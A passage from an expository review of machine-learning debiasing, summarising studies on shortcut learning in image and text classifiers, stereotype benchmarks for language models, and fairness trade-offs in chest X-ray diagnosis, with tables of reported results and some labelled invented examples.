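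They also tested methods on the original bird photographs used to make Waterbirds. The task is to identify 200 species, and it has no known bias.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| LfF | 74.0% | 14.4% |
| TAB | 73.0% | 18.9% |
| MaskTune | 70.1% | 10.0% |
| JTT | 69.9% | 12.2% |

Debiasing lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points. No species has more than 30 test images, so TAB's advantage on the worst species amounts to less than one image.

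JTT does worse when there is no shortcut because the images a standard model gets wrong are then mostly difficult, unclear or mislabelled. Repeating them many times makes the new model concentrate on unrepresentative cases.

Debiasing also can do little to raise accuracy when the label is easier to learn than the bias attribute, as when Nam and colleagues made colour the label on the digits. When Li and colleagues made gender the label in CelebA and hair colour the bias attribute, standard training reached 98.6% average accuracy and 90.6% worst-group accuracy. Their own debiasing method raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered the average by 2.8.

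### UrbanCars and its two shortcuts

Waterbirds has one shortcut, while UrbanCars has two so that researchers can test whether removing one makes a model rely more on the other. The task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. In the training images, city cars usually appear on city streets next to an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear in the countryside next to an object such as a cow.

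In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on image embeddings from CLIP, a large pretrained model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. They left CLIP unchanged and used its embeddings either as they were or after a debiasing method had altered them. The worst group below is images of one type of car where both the background and the object are misleading.

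| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.2% | 38.7% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts named | 76.6% | 21.0% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 90.6% | 81.2% |

PRISM uses a language model to identify features that might mislead a classifier, then alters the embeddings to remove them. PRISM-mini is a simpler version that needs no training. Both lowered the classifier's accuracy overall and in the worst group, so adding more conflicting images of this kind to the test set would not make them look better.

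The groups are small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 62 images, which would mean the plain classifier got 24 images in the worst group right and PRISM got 2. The plain classifier's 38.7% would then have a standard error of about 6 points, but the drop to 3.2% with PRISM is much too large to be chance.

The paper gives 81.18% both as the plain classifier's overall accuracy and as the new method's worst-group accuracy. The worst-group figure is an average over three runs, and a separate single run gave 83.87%. The overall figure is probably a mistake. The supplement gives the plain classifier's overall accuracy as 83.87%, and only that value fits the 45.16-point gap that Mertia and colleagues report between the classifier's overall and worst-group accuracy. With 83.87%, PRISM's loss of overall accuracy would be 22 points instead of 20.

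### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The language model's suggestions were part of the problem. The model receives only the class names, from which it can infer that city cars appear on city streets, but not that the dataset's designers placed cows beside country cars. Mertia and colleagues therefore replaced its suggestions with descriptions of the true background and object. This helped, but both versions of PRISM still did worse than no debiasing.

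They think the main reason is that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's embeddings. Each shortcut corresponds to a direction, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.58, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they are identical. If a method removes the background direction completely, about 81% of the object direction's length remains (√(1 − 0.58²)), and the classifier can still use it.

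With the background gone, training encourages the classifier to rely on the object. The background and the object each match the type of car in about 95% of training images, so a classifier that looks only at the object still gets about 95% of them right. Both shortcuts are misleading in only about one training image in 400, so there are few examples to correct it.

But this doesn't fully explain PRISM's results. Mertia and colleagues also report accuracy for all images with a misleading background and for all images with a misleading object. If the same type of car did worst on every measure, these figures imply the following:

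| Misleading feature | No debiasing | PRISM, true shortcuts named |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 98% | 81% |
| Object only | 92% | 73% |
| Both | 39% | 18% |

The plain classifier was usually correct when one feature was misleading but failed when two were. If PRISM had only shifted the classifier's reliance from the background to the object, or the reverse, accuracy should have fallen in at most one of the first two rows. It fell in both, so PRISM probably also removed information about the cars themselves, a risk that Mertia and colleagues mention.

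Their own method finds pairs of images that show different types of car but have very similar embeddings, without anyone having to name the shortcuts. In 95% of the 986 pairs it selected, the two images shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18% of all such pairs. It then learns a single transformation of the embeddings that moves these pairs apart and brings dissimilar images of the same type of car closer together. This raised both overall and worst-group accuracy.

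Naming the shortcuts can work with a different kind of method, one that edits the photographs. Seo and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs where most smiling people were young women and most unsmiling people were older men. BiasEdit detected gender and age as shortcuts and edited the photographs to break the correlations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 63.4%, while accuracy on the training mix barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.5%. A strengthened version of LfF, which doesn't identify the shortcuts, lowered worst-group accuracy to 34.8% and accuracy on the training mix to 38.2%.

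PRISM failed on UrbanCars but helped on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting training images, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 83.2% and overall accuracy from 90.8% to 91.8%. On Waterbirds, which has only one shortcut, it lowered both.

Better embeddings can also reduce the need for debiasing. Mertia and colleagues repeated the UrbanCars test with DINOv3, a model pretrained on images without text. A plain linear classifier on its embeddings reached 92.3% accuracy overall and 80.7% in the worst group, about as good as their debiased version of CLIP. Debiasing DINOv3's embeddings raised these figures only to 93.2% and 83.9%.

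## Biographies, tweets and questions: debiased language systems

Text classifiers can learn shortcuts too. In a widely used collection of online biographies, 91% of the nurses in the training data are women, compared with 15% of the surgeons, so a model that predicts occupations may rely on signs of gender. Another common dataset contains happy and sad tweets and uses dialect as a proxy for the author's ethnicity. In its training data, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. A happy tweet in African American English is therefore bias-aligned, and a sad one is bias-conflicting.

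### Eight methods on different training mixes

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested eight debiasing methods on both datasets. They varied the balance of labels, the balance of groups and the correlation between them in the training data, but kept the test data fixed. Each training mix was a blend:

new mix = (1 − α) × original mix + α × balanced mix

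Varying only the link between gender and occupation changed women's share of nurses from about 90% at α = 0 to 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2, which reverses the stereotype.

They measured unfairness as the root mean square, across labels, of the gap between the groups' true positive rates. With only two labels, this covers both the true positive rates and the false positive rates that equalised odds requires to be equal.

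With the original training tweets and a balanced test set, standard training had an accuracy of 72.5% and a gap of 39 points. All eight debiasing methods did better on both, with accuracies of 73% to 76% and gaps of 9 to 18 points. When Han and colleagues varied the correlation, the standard model's accuracy and gap changed greatly, while most debiased models stayed steady. Equal numbers did not guarantee the smallest gap, since a standard model was less fair when half of the happy training tweets were in African American English than when 40% were.

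The methods work in different ways:

- Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of group and label, while downsampling discards examples of common ones.
- Fair batch selection adjusts during training how often each combination appears.
- Adversarial training, which they tested in two versions, penalises a model if a second network can identify the group from its internal representation of the text.
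- Null-space projection removes the directions in that representation that reveal the group.
- Loss balancing penalises differences in loss, either between groups with the same label or, in the "global" version, between each combination and the overall average.

Their ranking depended on the data:

| Data | Did best | Fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, half happy and half sad | Most methods about equal | Null-space projection |
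| Tweets, mostly happy or mostly sad | Reweighting, global loss balancing | Most others |
| Biographies, only the gender link varied | Adversarial training (fairest) | Downsampling (least accurate) |
| Biographies, occupation sizes also varied | Global loss balancing | Fair batch selection (failed on extreme mixes) |
| Facebook posts, predicting a sentiment score | Null-space projection | Reweighting (no better than standard training) |

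Global loss balancing corrects for imbalance in both labels and groups, which helps when both are skewed. When only the link between gender and occupation varied, the version of loss balancing that compares groups within each occupation was fairer. Han and colleagues suggest that null-space projection did well on the Facebook posts because more complex methods overfitted the small dataset of 2,883 posts.

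Balancing the biographies made models fairer but did not raise their accuracy, and reversing the original mix lowered accuracy sharply. The biography test set kept the original mix, whereas the tweet test set was balanced.

### The same tweets in two proportions

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) kept the training data fixed and varied the test set instead. One set of test tweets was 80% aligned, like the training data, and the other was balanced. The table shows the accuracy of a standard model and a reweighted one in each cell of the balanced set.

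| | Standard | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sad, Standard American English (aligned) | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| Happy, African American English (aligned) | 86.8% | 72.8% |
| Sad, African American English (conflicting) | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| Happy, Standard American English (conflicting) | 62.5% | 74.3% |

Reweighting raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.3% on the balanced tweets but lowered it from 82.5% to 79.0% on the mostly aligned ones. The models with and without reweighting would be equally accurate on a test set with about 35% conflicting tweets, according to the same four-cell average used for COMPAS.

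Most of the other methods followed this pattern. Null-space projection did worse than standard training on both sets, at 72.6% and 64.3%, and its results varied widely between runs. Han and colleagues had found it slightly more accurate than standard training on balanced tweets, but they used a different language model.

On biographies from nine common professions, no method changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points on either test set. The standard model's gap was already small, at 9.5 points, and debiasing reduced it to 6.6 at best. This comparison is also less well controlled than the one for tweets. Women made up 42% of physicians in the training data but 74% in the test set that was supposed to match it, and physicians made up a fifth of that test set.

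### When a model can abstain

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person, but this helps only if its mistakes are concentrated among its least confident predictions. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, each misclassifying 100 of 1,000 biographies, and a person takes over each model's 200 least confident predictions. If those include 80 of the first model's mistakes and 40 of the second's, the first model makes 20 mistakes on the remaining 800 biographies and the second makes 60.

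Kuzmin and colleagues measured this ability by the area under the risk–coverage curve. The curve plots the error rate among the predictions a model keeps against the share of predictions it keeps, with the most confident kept first. A smaller area is better.

On the biographies with the original mix, resampling to balance the genders within professions lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 88.9% and increased the area from 369 to 464, or 26%. Comparing these changes directly exaggerates the contrast, because the fall in accuracy amounts to about 8% more mistakes. More mistakes increase the area even if the model ranks its predictions just as well as before. At these error rates, the area would grow by 8% if confidence were useless and by about 16% if it separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The 26% increase therefore suggests that resampling also made the model's confidence less reliable,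 though the estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 464 ± 78 from five runs.

Reweighting avoided most of this harm on the biographies. It increased the area by only 2% and had an accuracy of 89.5% and a gap of 7.4 points.

On tweets, the effect of reweighting on abstention depended on the test set, as did its effect on accuracy. Reweighting increased the area by 28% on the mostly aligned tweets and reduced it by 27% on the balanced ones. The extra mistakes alone could explain all of the 28% increase.

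Abstention can also change which method is fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues replaced the model's least certain predictions with correct answers, to simulate handing those cases to a person who makes no mistakes. On the balanced biographies, loss balancing was about as fair as the other methods when the model decided every case, but much less fair than even the standard model once people handled 15% of them. Reweighting was slightly less fair than the other debiasing methods when the model decided every case, but fairer than them when people handled more than 20%.

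Debiasing can also make it harder to recognise texts unlike the training data. Using the model's confidence to separate tweets from other texts scored 76.6 out of 100 for the standard tweet model and 69.3 for the one debiased by resampling. A method that compares each text's internal representation with those of the training data scored 95.4 for both models, so a better measure of uncertainty removed the problem.

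### Stereotypes in question answering

Large language models can answer questions about people without task-specific training, and developers often test them with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a section on BBQ.

In one BBQ question, two men enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The model must say who was unable to understand the discussion. This version is ambiguous, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. A disambiguated version adds the missing fact. If the man in the wheelchair didn't understand, the correct answer fits a stereotype about disabled people, and if the man with the briefcase didn't, it contradicts the stereotype.

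To score well, a model must answer "not enough information" to ambiguous questions and use the facts given to answer disambiguated ones. A model that always answers "not enough information" gets every disambiguated question wrong. A model that always follows the stereotype is right only on disambiguated questions whose correct answer matches the stereotype.

Suppose a developer adds the instruction "do not rely on stereotypes" and the model becomes more cautious. With invented numbers, the results might be:

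| Question type | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 200 | 70% | 95% |
| Disambiguated, fits the stereotype | 100 | 95% | 80% |
| Disambiguated, contradicts the stereotype | 100 | 85% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, and the 10-point gap between the two kinds of disambiguated question disappears. But accuracy on disambiguated questions falls from 90% to 80%, and the gap closes only because the model now fails to use facts that it used before. The instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of users' questions were ambiguous. If 10% were, it would lower overall accuracy from 88% to 81.5%.

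### Questions where group differences matter

In BBQ, a person's group is never a good reason for an answer, but the right answer to some other questions does depend on it. For example, the draft in the United States has applied only to men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias.

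They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them the same. Four sets cover facts, on subjects such as law and asylum, and four cover value judgments, such as whether to increase a group's representation in an occupation. Each question offers three answers: one group, the other group, or no difference. A model that always chooses "no difference" gets half of each set right.

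Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on BBQ and another established fairness benchmark, but rarely above 75% on Wang and colleagues' two measures. The first is accuracy on questions that call for a distinction, and the second compares how often a model makes the right distinction with how often it makes one where it shouldn't. More capable models did better on the second measure but not on the first.

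Wang and colleagues then tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. In nearly every case, the prompts lowered accuracy on questions that call for a distinction. The effect was largest on questions of value, but it also appeared on factual ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. Asylum questions were the exception, possibly because the prompts made models more likely to grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them even where they shouldn't.

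Those tests used models from 2024. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the four sets on values with ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna. After each model answered, they used a follow-up prompt to have it answer again. The results below for GPT-5.6-Luna are averages over three such prompts, and the middle column follows from the other two because each set is evenly split.

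| Subject | Groups should be treated differently | Groups should be treated the same (calculated) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions (adapted from BBQ) | 17.2% → 0.8% | 96.9% → 97.6% | 57.1% → 49.2% |
| Harmful statements | 27.1% → 12.0% | 91.9% → 94.8% | 59.5% → 53.4% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% → 24.8% | 44.0% → 90.7% | 60.4% → 57.7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% → 11.6% | 96.0% → 99.8% | 67.9% → 55.7% |

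On affirmative action, the prompts raised accuracy by 47 points on the half of the questions that called for equal treatment and lowered it by 52 points on the other half, so overall accuracy fell by less than three points. The prompts would have raised overall accuracy if more than about 53% of the questions had called for equal treatment.

The prompts also had different effects, which the average doesn't show. Two of them reduced accuracy to about 5% and 6% on the affirmative-action questions that call for a distinction. Accuracy on the rest was nearly 100%, so the model was answering "no difference" almost every time. With the third prompt, overall accuracy rose to 67.8%. This was probably the prompt that only repeats the question without mentioning bias, but the paper's tables label the three prompts inconsistently.

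In 33 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four subjects, the follow-up prompts lowered accuracy on questions that call for a distinction. Overall accuracy fell in 21 combinations, rose in 18 and stayed the same in one.

"Accuracy" on these sets means agreement with the values their authors chose. Someone who opposes affirmative action would not count "no additional effort is needed" as a mistake. Wang and colleagues advise users to pick the sets whose values they share. The evidence that debiasing prompts make models deny facts doesn't depend on such values, but it comes only from the older models.

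### Teaching a model when to distinguish

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models often default to treating groups equally because that is the simpler rule. They therefore have the model first classify whether group membership matters in the situation, and then answer the question. In 28 of the 40 cases, this method was the most accurate of the five prompting methods they compared on questions that call for distinguishing between groups.

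But it can overcorrect. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6-Luna's first step classified group membership as relevant to 96.7% of questions, though it was relevant to only half. Its accuracy rose to 89.7% on questions calling for a distinction but fell to 14.0% on the others, so overall accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 51.9%. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first-step answer, overall accuracy reached 85.9%, so the model's main difficulty on this subject was deciding when a distinction was appropriate. On harmful assumptions and harmful statements, supplying that answer made much less difference for most models.

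Training can also help. *DART* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on answers from a stronger one. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%, but the first round of training also made some of the model's explanations more harmful, so a second round trained the model on corrected versions of them. The harm measurements are uncertain because the automatic classifiers that produced them were not designed for answers that have to mention demographic groups. The main tests also used Wang and colleagues' questions, and no other large, independent benchmark of this kind exists to test whether the improvement carries over.

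## Chest X-rays: parity by lowering performance, and tests at new hospitals

In the invented question-answering example, an instruction to avoid stereotypes closed a gap by making the model worse at both kinds of question. In medicine, closing a gap this way can lead to missed diseases.

Suppose a classifier is used to detect pneumonia in two groups, each with 1,000 sick patients. It detects 900 cases in group A and 800 in group B, so the true positive rates are 90% and 80%. A developer can reach equal opportunity by making the classifier miss another 100 patients in group A. Both rates are then 80%, but nobody in group B benefits, and the share of all sick patients detected falls from 85% to 80%.

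The developer could instead flag more people in group B until the classifier finds 900 sick patients there too. This would cause more false alarms among healthy people in group B. Equal opportunity allows that, but equalised odds may not, as in the credit example.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some predictions with coin tosses also narrows a gap. If coin tosses replaced half of the predictions in the example, the true positive rates would be about 70% and 65%. This would halve the gap but leave both groups worse off.

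Levelling down also happens in systems already in use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined VRS, which Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. VRS improved the fairness measures in the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The settlement did not prohibit reducing the total number of people reached.

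### Equalised odds on chest X-rays

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict 14 labels from chest X-rays in three public datasets. True positive rates differed by sex, age, race and type of insurance in every dataset and for every label.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested whether debiasing could remove such gaps. They used two of the same datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, which together hold nearly 600,000 images. Separate models predicted pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), fractures and "No Finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. For "No Finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy.

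They compared standard training with nine other methods. One balanced the data by repeating images from smaller groups, and another trained a separate model for each group. Four pushed the model towards equalised odds, and three, including Group DRO and JTT, tried to improve performance for the worst-served group.

For three of the equalised-odds methods, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty for unequal predictions. With a large enough penalty, the gaps between ethnic groups on "No Finding" fell to zero, but predictions got worse for every group, including the one that was worst served at the start. Wherever the true positive rate rose, the true negative rate fell. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) dropped sharply, and the predicted probabilities became much less reliable.

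The methods designed to help the worst-served group did not cause this much harm, but none of them did better than simply balancing the data. JTT and another reweighting method seemed to make that group's results worse.

With standard training and a single threshold, the model called a larger share of sick Black patients healthy than of sick white patients, but it also correctly identified a larger share of healthy Black patients. AUC and the reliability of the predicted probabilities did not differ significantly between the two groups. The gap in error rates therefore came mostly from where the threshold fell in each group's scores, rather than from the model reading one group's X-rays less well.

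Debiasing against a shortcut aims to stop a model from relying on misleading cues, whereas a parity penalty only requires the groups' error rates to match. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapsed lung. A model that learns to look for drains will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. In *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a set of classifiers to learn such shortcuts, using the same loss as LfF's biased network. A second model learns to agree with these classifiers where they are right and disagree where they are wrong. If this works, the second model finds more untreated patients because it looks at the lung.

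### Improving the worst-served group instead

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) tested debiasing on ten medical imaging datasets, including the two X-ray collections, skin photographs, eye images, and scans of the brain, heart and lungs. The datasets ranged in size from 110 scans to about 371,000 images. They trained more than 7,000 models and ranked eleven methods, including standard training, by overall AUC, by the AUC of the worst-served group, and by the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. No method was significantly better than standard training on any of these measures, whether the test images came from the same source as the training data or a different one.

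Debiasing could still help on some datasets, because the statistical test looked for a method that ranked higher consistently across datasets. Zong and colleagues suggest that a method that corrects one kind of bias could help where that bias dominates and fail where the data also have other problems, such as unreliable labels. They didn't measure whether gaps closed because one group gained or the other lost, but they cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that parity methods for large image models usually lowered performance for the better-served group, and often for both groups.

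The choice between trained models made more difference. Zong and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the settings of standard training. The usual rule picked the model with the best overall performance. Another considered only models that no alternative could beat for one group without doing worse for another, and picked the one with the highest AUC for the worst-served group. This rule ranked about 1.5 out of 3 on average for that group's AUC, compared with about 2.5 for the usual rule, and did not significantly lower overall AUC.

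Minimax fairness, which means choosing the model that performs best for its worst-served group, can select a different model from choosing the smallest gap between groups. The true positive rates below are invented, and the false positive rates are the same throughout.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Levelled down | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Better for both groups | 95% | 83% | 12 points |
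| Best for group B | 87% | 85% | 2 points |

The levelled-down model ranks best if only the gap between groups counts, and the model that is better for both groups ranks worst. The last model, which lowers group A's rate by three points and raises group B's by five, is best under minimax fairness. Minimax fairness alone doesn't distinguish the standard model from the levelled-down one, because group B's rate is 80% in both. Zong and colleagues' rule does, because it excludes any model if another does better for one group and no worse for the rest.

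The third row resembles their result with SWAD, a method that averages many versions of a network from different points in its training. SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUC, although its lead over standard training was not significant. It improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) propose a related rule called levelling up. It requires a minimum rate for every group rather than equal rates, for example that the classifier finds at least 85% of the sick patients in each. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that minimax fairness usually treats inaccuracy as the only harm, whereas levelling up can set a minimum for whichever rate matters most to the people affected.

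Levelling up usually loses more accuracy than ordinary parity for the same reduction in the gap. As with the credit thresholds, closing a gap loses the least accuracy when one group's rate is raised and the other's is lowered. Raising only the lower rate means changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Parity came from raising one sex's rate and lowering the other's. They call this levelling down, but it differs from the pure form in the pneumonia example because one group gained. They concede that such results don't show whether the other group's loss was necessary.

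### Is levelling down ever justified?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that lowering performance for one group to reach parity is rarely justified, using lung cancer screening as an example. Suppose a system misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. A developer can change its least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This causes more unnecessary scans but catches more cancers, so it may well be worthwhile. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap still remains, the only way to close it is to change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients' cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

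Philosophers call this kind of argument the levelling-down objection. If some groups had less public housing than others, strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, would have to say that abolishing it would be an improvement in at least one respect. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they also care how well off people are. The objection is especially strong for diagnosis, because detecting one patient's cancer doesn't use up something another patient needs. It is weaker for scarce goods such as university places, where one group may have to lose an advantage for another to gain.

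One reply is that error rates are still worth comparing even if nobody should force them to be equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that a gap is a useful warning, and the chest X-ray data provide an example. All the models did much worse on older patients, so Zhang and colleagues checked the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had marked "No Finding" and agreed with that label for only 64.1% of them. Even a perfect model would therefore appear to recognise only about 64% of the healthy patients in this sample.

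The labels were about equally accurate across sexes and ethnic groups, but they were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Poor labels may explain part of the age gap, but older patients also often have several illnesses, which makes their X-rays harder to interpret. A parity penalty would have hidden the labeling problem by making the error rates match. Correcting the labels might reduce the gap without harming anyone.

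Others might defend levelling down as a temporary way to put pressure on institutions. When same-sex couples challenged Oregon's marriage law, Benton County stopped issuing any marriage licences until the courts settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise withhold a model's best performance from a well-served group until the model works acceptably for everyone. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that equalised odds gives lenders a reason to collect better data. But in a hospital, some patients would get less accurate diagnoses in the meantime, and it would be safer to delay the model's release.

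A loss to one group is easier to justify when another group gains from it, particularly if errors do more harm in the group that gains. Suppose a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up scans and moves 200 of them from group A to group B. It then misses 12 more cancers in group A and finds 10 more in group B, so it misses two more overall. The move may still reduce total harm if group B's patients have fewer other check-ups, because a missed cancer there may go undiscovered for longer. If each missed cancer in group B does 1.5 times as much harm as one in group A, finding 10 more in group B prevents as much harm as finding 15 more in group A, which outweighs the 12 missed.

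Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such a loss can be justified and don't count it as levelling down in their strict sense. Zong and colleagues similarly suggest that equality between groups matters more when a hospital shares out something scarce, such as intensive care beds, and that the worst-served group's results matter more in diagnosis.

Unequal harm also affects which errors to compare. Two groups can have the same overall accuracy even if the model mostly misses disease in one and mostly raises false alarms in the other. False alarms can lead to needless surgery, so levelling up can also go too far.

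*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes group fairness criteria as a way to check for structural injustice between groups, not as a test of whether a model satisfies a whole theory of justice. On this view, the objection doesn't count against measuring parity, but it does count against using models like Zhang and colleagues' most heavily penalised ones, which had equal error rates and were worse for everyone.

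### Models tested at other hospitals

A hospital that buys a model usually has different patients and equipment from the one that supplied the training data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model's fairness carries over to a new hospital. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, then tested them on images from Stanford, Bethesda in Maryland, Alicante in Spain, and Hanoi. The models predicted "No Finding", pneumothorax, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of sick patients the model missed.

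On the Boston images, standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was 20 points. Some debiasing methods could close that gap with little change in AUC, either overall or in the worst-served group.

This result is better than the one Zhang and colleagues reported two years earlier, but Yang and colleagues focused on one type of error for each disease, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to equalise both. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores. For "No Finding", models with a smaller gap between age groups in missed disease tended to have a larger gap in how reliable their predicted probabilities were (a correlation of −0.85).

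Across the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable:

| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups, so choosing the model that was fairest in Boston would have worked well in that case. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax across combinations of sex and race, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

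One model, trained at Stanford to predict "No Finding", missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On the Boston images, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 points for men, and that difference accounts for nearly all of the resulting 3.2-point gap. As with the defendants in the COMPAS section, equal error rates carry over only if the model scores people with the same group and label similarly in both places.

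The high correlations for AUC show that the better models in Boston were also the better ones elsewhere, not that the models worked equally well there. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the true negative rate) on data from new sites, although their sensitivity (the true positive rate) mostly stayed above 85%.

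### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. Then they applied each rule in 42 combinations of external dataset, disease and patient characteristic, and measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than that of the fairest model available for that site.

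Picking the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race worked better for keeping gaps small at new hospitals than picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Yang and colleagues measured this information by freezing each model's features and training a simple classifier to predict those characteristics from them. Among the training methods, one that penalises features containing information about the group gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals on average.

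A possible explanation is that the link between disease and a trait such as age varies between hospitals, so a model that relies less on that trait is less affected when the link changes. In the original data, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases the paper lists.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the published P values suggest. Yang and colleagues report a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for one comparison between the rules, but the test they used can't produce a value that small from only 42 results per rule. They appear to have compared 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, in which case the P value depends partly on how many times they resampled.

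Removing demographic information can also be a mistake when that information is relevant to the disease, as sex is to breast cancer. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's results for each group after they start using it.

### What larger models change

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, and add a small component for each diagnosis. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested three such components on Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model. The most complex one combined features from several layers and had the highest AUC for all eight labels. For pneumonia, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the simplest. But higher accuracy did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The racial gap shrank for lung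 lesions and grew for pneumonia.

Their results also qualify the finding about demographic information. When the component used only Rad-DINO's early layers, its features were the least predictive of race, with an AUC of about 0.87 compared with 0.95 for the late layers. But the early layers also produced some of the largest gaps in diagnosis, so a developer can't assume that a model is fair just because it encodes little about race.

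This doesn't overturn Yang and colleagues' selection rule. Gupta and colleagues compared only four combinations of layers, measured AUC rather than missed diagnoses, and tested only on the Boston dataset, so they didn't examine what happens at a new hospital.

Other recent studies also advise against relying on a single fix. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) found some bias in most of the models it compared. Training on all patients usually worked better than training on one subgroup. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) tested debiasing on CheXpert and a set of skin images. The effects varied with the dataset, the type of model and the fairness measure, and a method that improved one measure did not necessarily improve another.

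## Public programmes and property tax: gains in both from better predictions

On a fixed population with correct labels, a parity constraint can't raise the best attainable accuracy, as the credit score example showed. But public bodies rarely use the best attainable model, and better data can raise that limit. Accuracy and fairness can then improve together, with no change to the test set or its labels.

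### On the frontier and below it

Imagine a plot with the gap between groups on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each possible model is a point. The frontier is the upper edge of these points, the highest accuracy attainable at each size of gap. With invented numbers, it might run through these four:

| Gap between groups | Highest attainable accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 78% |
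| 2 points | 80% |
| 5 points | 82% |
| 10 points | 84% |

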